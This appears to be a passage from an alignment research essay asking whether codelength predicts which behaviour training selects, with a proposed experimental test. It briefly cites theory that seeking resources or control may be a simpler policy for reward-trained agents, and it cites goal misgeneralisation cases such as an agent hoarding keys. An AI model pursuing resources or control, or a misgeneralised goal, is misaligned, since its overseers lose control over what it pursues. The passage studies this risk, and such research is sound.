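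Lyle and colleagues also combined the predictions of several models in a weighted sum. They proved that the best weighting gives the most weight to the model with the shortest codelength by this bound, under certain assumptions that include independent errors. In experiments with ordinary deep networks, a similar sum of training losses predicted both test accuracy and the weight that training assigned to each model. These results compare separate models learning the same labels, so they don't show whether training selects between two rules in the same way within one network. Marty and colleagues' results suggest that it sometimes does in small networks.

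*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) concludes from theory that, for agents trained by reward, a simple policy can be preferred to a more complex one that earns more reward. The paper suggests that gaining resources or control might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each environment. The theory measures complexity by the geometry of the regret landscape, so it doesn't directly support codelength as a predictor of which behavior training selects.

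### The case against

A gradient-trained network learns competing rules at the same time, but codelengths are measured by training on each rule separately. Lovering and colleagues found that models could learn both features in isolation, yet one could hide the other when both were present. Once a shortcut predicts most labels correctly, the remaining errors may provide little training signal for learning anything else. The codelength of the intended rule doesn't capture this effect because it is measured without the shortcut.

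Codelength is measured on correct outputs that someone supplies, but an agent trained by reward has to discover good actions for itself. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, which required keys. When keys were plentiful, it sought out more than it could use. The researchers suggest that it learned to seek keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned rewards. Two behaviors could take the same number of bits to learn from recorded actions and still differ greatly in how often an agent finds them by chance.

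The ranking can also depend on the learner, so a prediction made with one training procedure may fail for another. The most serious difficulty may be thinking of the alternative behaviors. A researcher can measure the codelength of "move right" only after thinking of it, and the comparison would be misleading if an unexpected behavior had an even shorter codelength.

### A direct test

A direct test would use many pairs of behaviors that give the same outputs on some inputs and different outputs on others. For each pair, researchers would measure the SDL of each behavior on a set of inputs that includes some where the two differ. They would then fine-tune fresh copies of the model only on inputs where the behaviors agree, and test which behavior the model shows where they differ. One of Langosco and colleagues' experiments would provide a good first pair. They trained an agent to reach a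 yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. If codelength predicts the choice, "go to the yellow object" should take fewer bits for that learner than "go to the line".

Researchers could test whether codelength affects which behavior training selects by first training the model to make one behavior easier to learn. Lovering and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, in which training on an intermediate task makes a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning. If the selected behavior changed along with the codelengths, that would be much stronger evidence than a correlation. A control group would need the same amount of unrelated training, as in the experiments on teaching a skill first.
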